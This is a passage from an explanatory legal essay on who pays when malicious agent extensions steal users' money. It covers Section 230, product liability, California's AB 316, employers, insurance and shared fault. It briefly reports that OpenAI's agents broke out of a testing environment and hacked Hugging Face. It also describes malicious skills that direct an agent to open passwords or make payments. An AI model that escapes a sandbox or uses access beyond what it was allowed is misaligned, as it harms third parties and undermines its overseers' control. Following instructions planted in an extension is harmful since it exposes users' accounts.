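The ruling leaves victims little room to sue, as the Northern District of California's *Kapil v. Apple, Inc* (2025) shows. Three people had lost money through fake trading apps, one of them $1,236,000. The judge dismissed their complaint, with permission to try again, because they hadn't identified which of Apple's statements they had read, or shown that they had read them before downloading the apps. They also couldn't recover their losses as restitution, because the thieves, not Apple, had taken the money.

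In July 2026, three more people sued Apple over a fake version of the Sparrow wallet, which they say lost them about $1.8 million between them. In *Ramirez et al v Apple Inc* (2026), they quote nearly twenty years of Apple's safety marketing, possibly to avoid the problem in *Kapil*. They also claim negligence and strict product liability. Those claims look difficult after *Diep*, and so far they are only allegations.

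Dana would probably do worse than any of them. OpenClaw and Anthropic both tell users that their labels have limits, so there may be no false promise to sue over. Her skill was free, so a consumer law about sales would be harder to use. And if her agent chose the skill by itself, as agents sometimes do, she never saw a badge or a slogan and can't say one persuaded her.

Under this reading of Section 230, a directory takes on more legal risk by praising its checks than by skipping them. That encourages honest labels but gives directories very little reason to improve the checks.

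But Section 230 doesn't obviously protect the maker of the host. In *Diep* the court distinguished publishing decisions from duties that are fully independent of monitoring or publishing other people's content. A complaint that the host gave every skill access to every password is about the host's own design. When one company runs both the directory and the host, a careful lawyer would sue over the host's design rather than the directory.

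### A dog collar and a laptop battery

Strict product liability makes a seller pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the seller was careful. American courts have disagreed about whether an online marketplace counts as a seller, mostly in cases against Amazon.

Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar on Amazon from a seller called The Furry Gang. A ring on the collar broke, and the leash sprang back and blinded her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the seller. In 2019, a federal appeals court ruled that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law, partly because it might be the only party a victim could reach. It also held that Section 230 protected Amazon from some of her claims, such as the claim that it failed to publish warnings, but not from claims about its part in the sale. The court then agreed to rehear the case with more judges, which cancelled the ruling, and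 the parties settled before it ruled again.

Angela Bolger suffered severe burns when a replacement laptop battery she had bought on Amazon exploded. A California appeal court held in 2020 that Amazon could be strictly liable, because it had stored the battery, taken her payment and shipped it in Amazon packaging. In 2021, another California court extended this to a hoverboard that Amazon had never stored. But the Texas Supreme Court ruled for Amazon that same year, after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control whose seller could not be found. The court's reason was that Amazon had never owned the remote.

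Dana's lawyer could use the reasoning about untraceable sellers, which fits her case exactly, but the rest fits badly. Amazon took a share of each sale and customers suffered physical injuries, whereas ClawHub charges nothing and Dana lost money. Courts also haven't settled whether software is a product for this purpose. A directory that sold skills and took a commission would be closer to Amazon's position, at least in California.

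### Claims that the AI acted alone

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, often called AB 316 after the bill that created it, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this law, a host maker or model developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent decided for itself to open Dana's passwords.

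AB 316 doesn't make anybody automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how much of the fault belongs to others. With a malicious extension there is always an attacker, and the host maker would blame them.

In September 2026 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI after the company's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The case is the first big test of the law, though it doesn't involve an extension. The complaint relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. On 16 November, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI over the attack, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading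 the public about testing, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

Those cases could settle when a developer is liable for its own agents, but they won't settle who is liable when someone else's skill misdirects an agent. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

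Congress could settle part of this question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems. The grounds include careless design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous defects, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. The bill would also restrict unfair waivers of liability. It would override state laws only where they conflict with it, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out, so AB 316 would probably survive. But the bill hadn't moved past introduction by late August 2026, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

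### If Dana was at work

Dana's employer owes her nothing if she installed the skill on her own laptop for her own receipts. But California requires employers to reimburse losses that employees suffer as a direct consequence of their duties, so she would have a decent claim if she needed the skill for her job, especially if it was on the company's approved list.

The employer faces a greater legal risk from its customers. If the skill had stolen customers' bank details from Dana's work computer, the customers could sue the company, which is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work. The company has also "used" AI under AB 316, so it couldn't blame the agent. An employer that let staff install anything would struggle to show reasonable care, since an approved list costs little per employee.

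These are the most promising routes for each defendant:

| Defendant | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Compensation under the Digital Services Act, if the platform skipped a trader check that it owed | False statements by the platform about its checks |
| Host's maker | National negligence or contract law, or the new directive if the skill destroyed personal files | Careless design of the host, if the court allows a claim for lost money |
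| Model's developer | The same, but with more difficulty in proving a fault | The same, and in California the developer can't blame the AI |
| Employer | National employment law | Reimbursement in some states, if Dana installed the skill for her job |

### Whether liability would improve the checks

Dana could easily sue everyone and recover nothing. Many people would conclude that the law should make platforms pay. A platform that bears the losses has a reason to buy better scanners, hire reviewers and reject skills that look dubious. Today, users bear most of the losses when a platform misses a harmful skill.

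The effect of making a platform liable depends on whether the standard is negligence or strict liability. In the earlier example of a directory of 65,000 skills, a good scanner missed 22 of the 217 malicious ones. If each of the 22 had 1,000 installers who lost $1,500, the total harm would be $33 million. A platform that had scanned every skill and paid people to read the flagged ones, at a cost of about $69,000, could well owe nothing under negligence, but it would owe the whole $33 million under strict liability. Strict liability therefore gives the platform a reason to look for better checks than a court would think to require, and also to list fewer skills.

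ClawHub earns nothing from installs and couldn't pay such a bill, so its managers would sensibly close it. The skills would still be available on GitHub and in forums, where nobody would scan them. A commercial directory could cover the bill by charging about 50 cents for each of its 65 million installs. Strict liability would therefore tend to replace free directories with commercial ones.

Platforms would also become choosier about developers. An indemnity from a student with $2,000 in savings is worth far less than one from an insured company, so the easiest way for a platform to protect itself would be to accept only established companies. It would then drop good skills from unknown authors, even if they were safe.

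The risk that worries me most about careless drafting is one the next paragraph's history illustrates.

In 1995, a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling made it safer for a service not to look at its users' posts, and Congress passed Section 230 the next year largely to remove that incentive. Liability that depends on what a platform knows could bring the incentive back. ClawHub's scanners marked 25,504 skills as suspicious, and after a theft a lawyer could present any of those results as proof that OpenClaw had known of the danger. To avoid that risk, a platform might scan less or delete the results.

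Liability may also deter less than you would expect from the $33 million, because few people who lose $1,500 will hire a lawyer. Fines from a regulator don't depend on victims coming forward, which is a point in favour of the European approach.

### Safe harbours for reasonable review

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A business that follows a recognised cybersecurity standard can use that as a defence if somebody sues it for failing to protect their data.

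A safe harbour for directories could require them to verify publishers' identities, scan every version, remove malicious skills within a deadline such as the 48 hours in the UK code, and notify hosts of each removal. A directory that did all this wouldn't be liable for harm from a malicious skill it missed. It would lose this protection if it ignored its own scanner's findings, so it would have a strong reason to act on them and no reason to avoid scanning.

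The weakness is that companies do only what the list requires. A rule written in February 2026 might have accepted a VirusTotal scan as reasonable, although VirusTotal later caught only a quarter of the skills that human reviewers thought worth flagging. Testing results as well would be better. An independent laboratory could submit harmless imitations of malicious skills through a private channel and publish the share that each directory caught. Directories would then compete on sensitivity, which almost none of them report now.

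A simpler condition, suggested by the European rule about naming a responsible business, would be that a platform owes compensation only when it can't identify the author. That would have helped Dana, and even a small platform could comply. Because thieves can use stolen identities, the platform would have to name someone the victim can sue.

### Insurance

Dana's quickest remedy may be her bank. US rules generally limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if she reports it within two business days of learning about it. EU rules set the limit at €50, unless she was grossly negligent. Neither set of rules usually helps with stolen cryptocurrency, which many of the ClawHavoc skills targeted.

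How the money left Dana's account also matters. If a thief logged in with her password, she didn't authorise the transfer. If the skill got her own agent to make the payment, the bank might argue that she had given the agent access to her account. That dispute will probably reach a court before long.

Platforms and host makers could buy insurance of their own. An insurer that charged less for better scanning would reward good checks before any lawsuit. But insurers prefer losses that happen independently, and one bad update to an extension can harm many users at once. If an update to a skill with a million users cost each of them $1,500, the losses would reach $1.5 billion in a week. An insurer would have to cap its cover far below that, leaving the worst cases uninsured.

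### When the user ignored a warning

The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in its analysis of AB 316, quotes the state's general rule that people are liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that victims brought the injury on themselves. California courts apply this rule by dividing the fault. If a jury found Dana a quarter to blame for an $8,000 loss, she would receive $6,000. Under the new directive, European courts can also reduce an award when the victim was careless.

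In his barge case, Hand applied his formula to the barge's owner, who was claiming for the loss, and found the owner careless. By the same test, Dana wasn't careless to skip reading the skill, because the time it would have taken was worth more than the loss she could expect to avoid. A general warning to install only what she trusts doesn't change that, because it contains no information about this skill.

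A specific warning does shift some responsibility to the user. In the base-rate example, a flagged skill had about a 5.7% chance of being malicious, even though 17 of every 18 flags were false alarms. With $1,500 at stake, the expected loss was $85. Unless the skill was worth more than that to her, Dana should have found another receipt sorter. A court could fairly reduce her award if she had clicked past a clear message that a scanner had flagged this skill for possible password theft.

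Permission prompts are harder to judge because people often approve them by habit. A host maker that knows this can't reasonably treat a user's fiftieth click of the day as informed consent. The preamble to the European directive similarly counts a user's lapse of concentration as foreseeable behaviour that a manufacturer should allow for. A host maker that wants users to share the blame would therefore do well to show fewer, more specific warnings.
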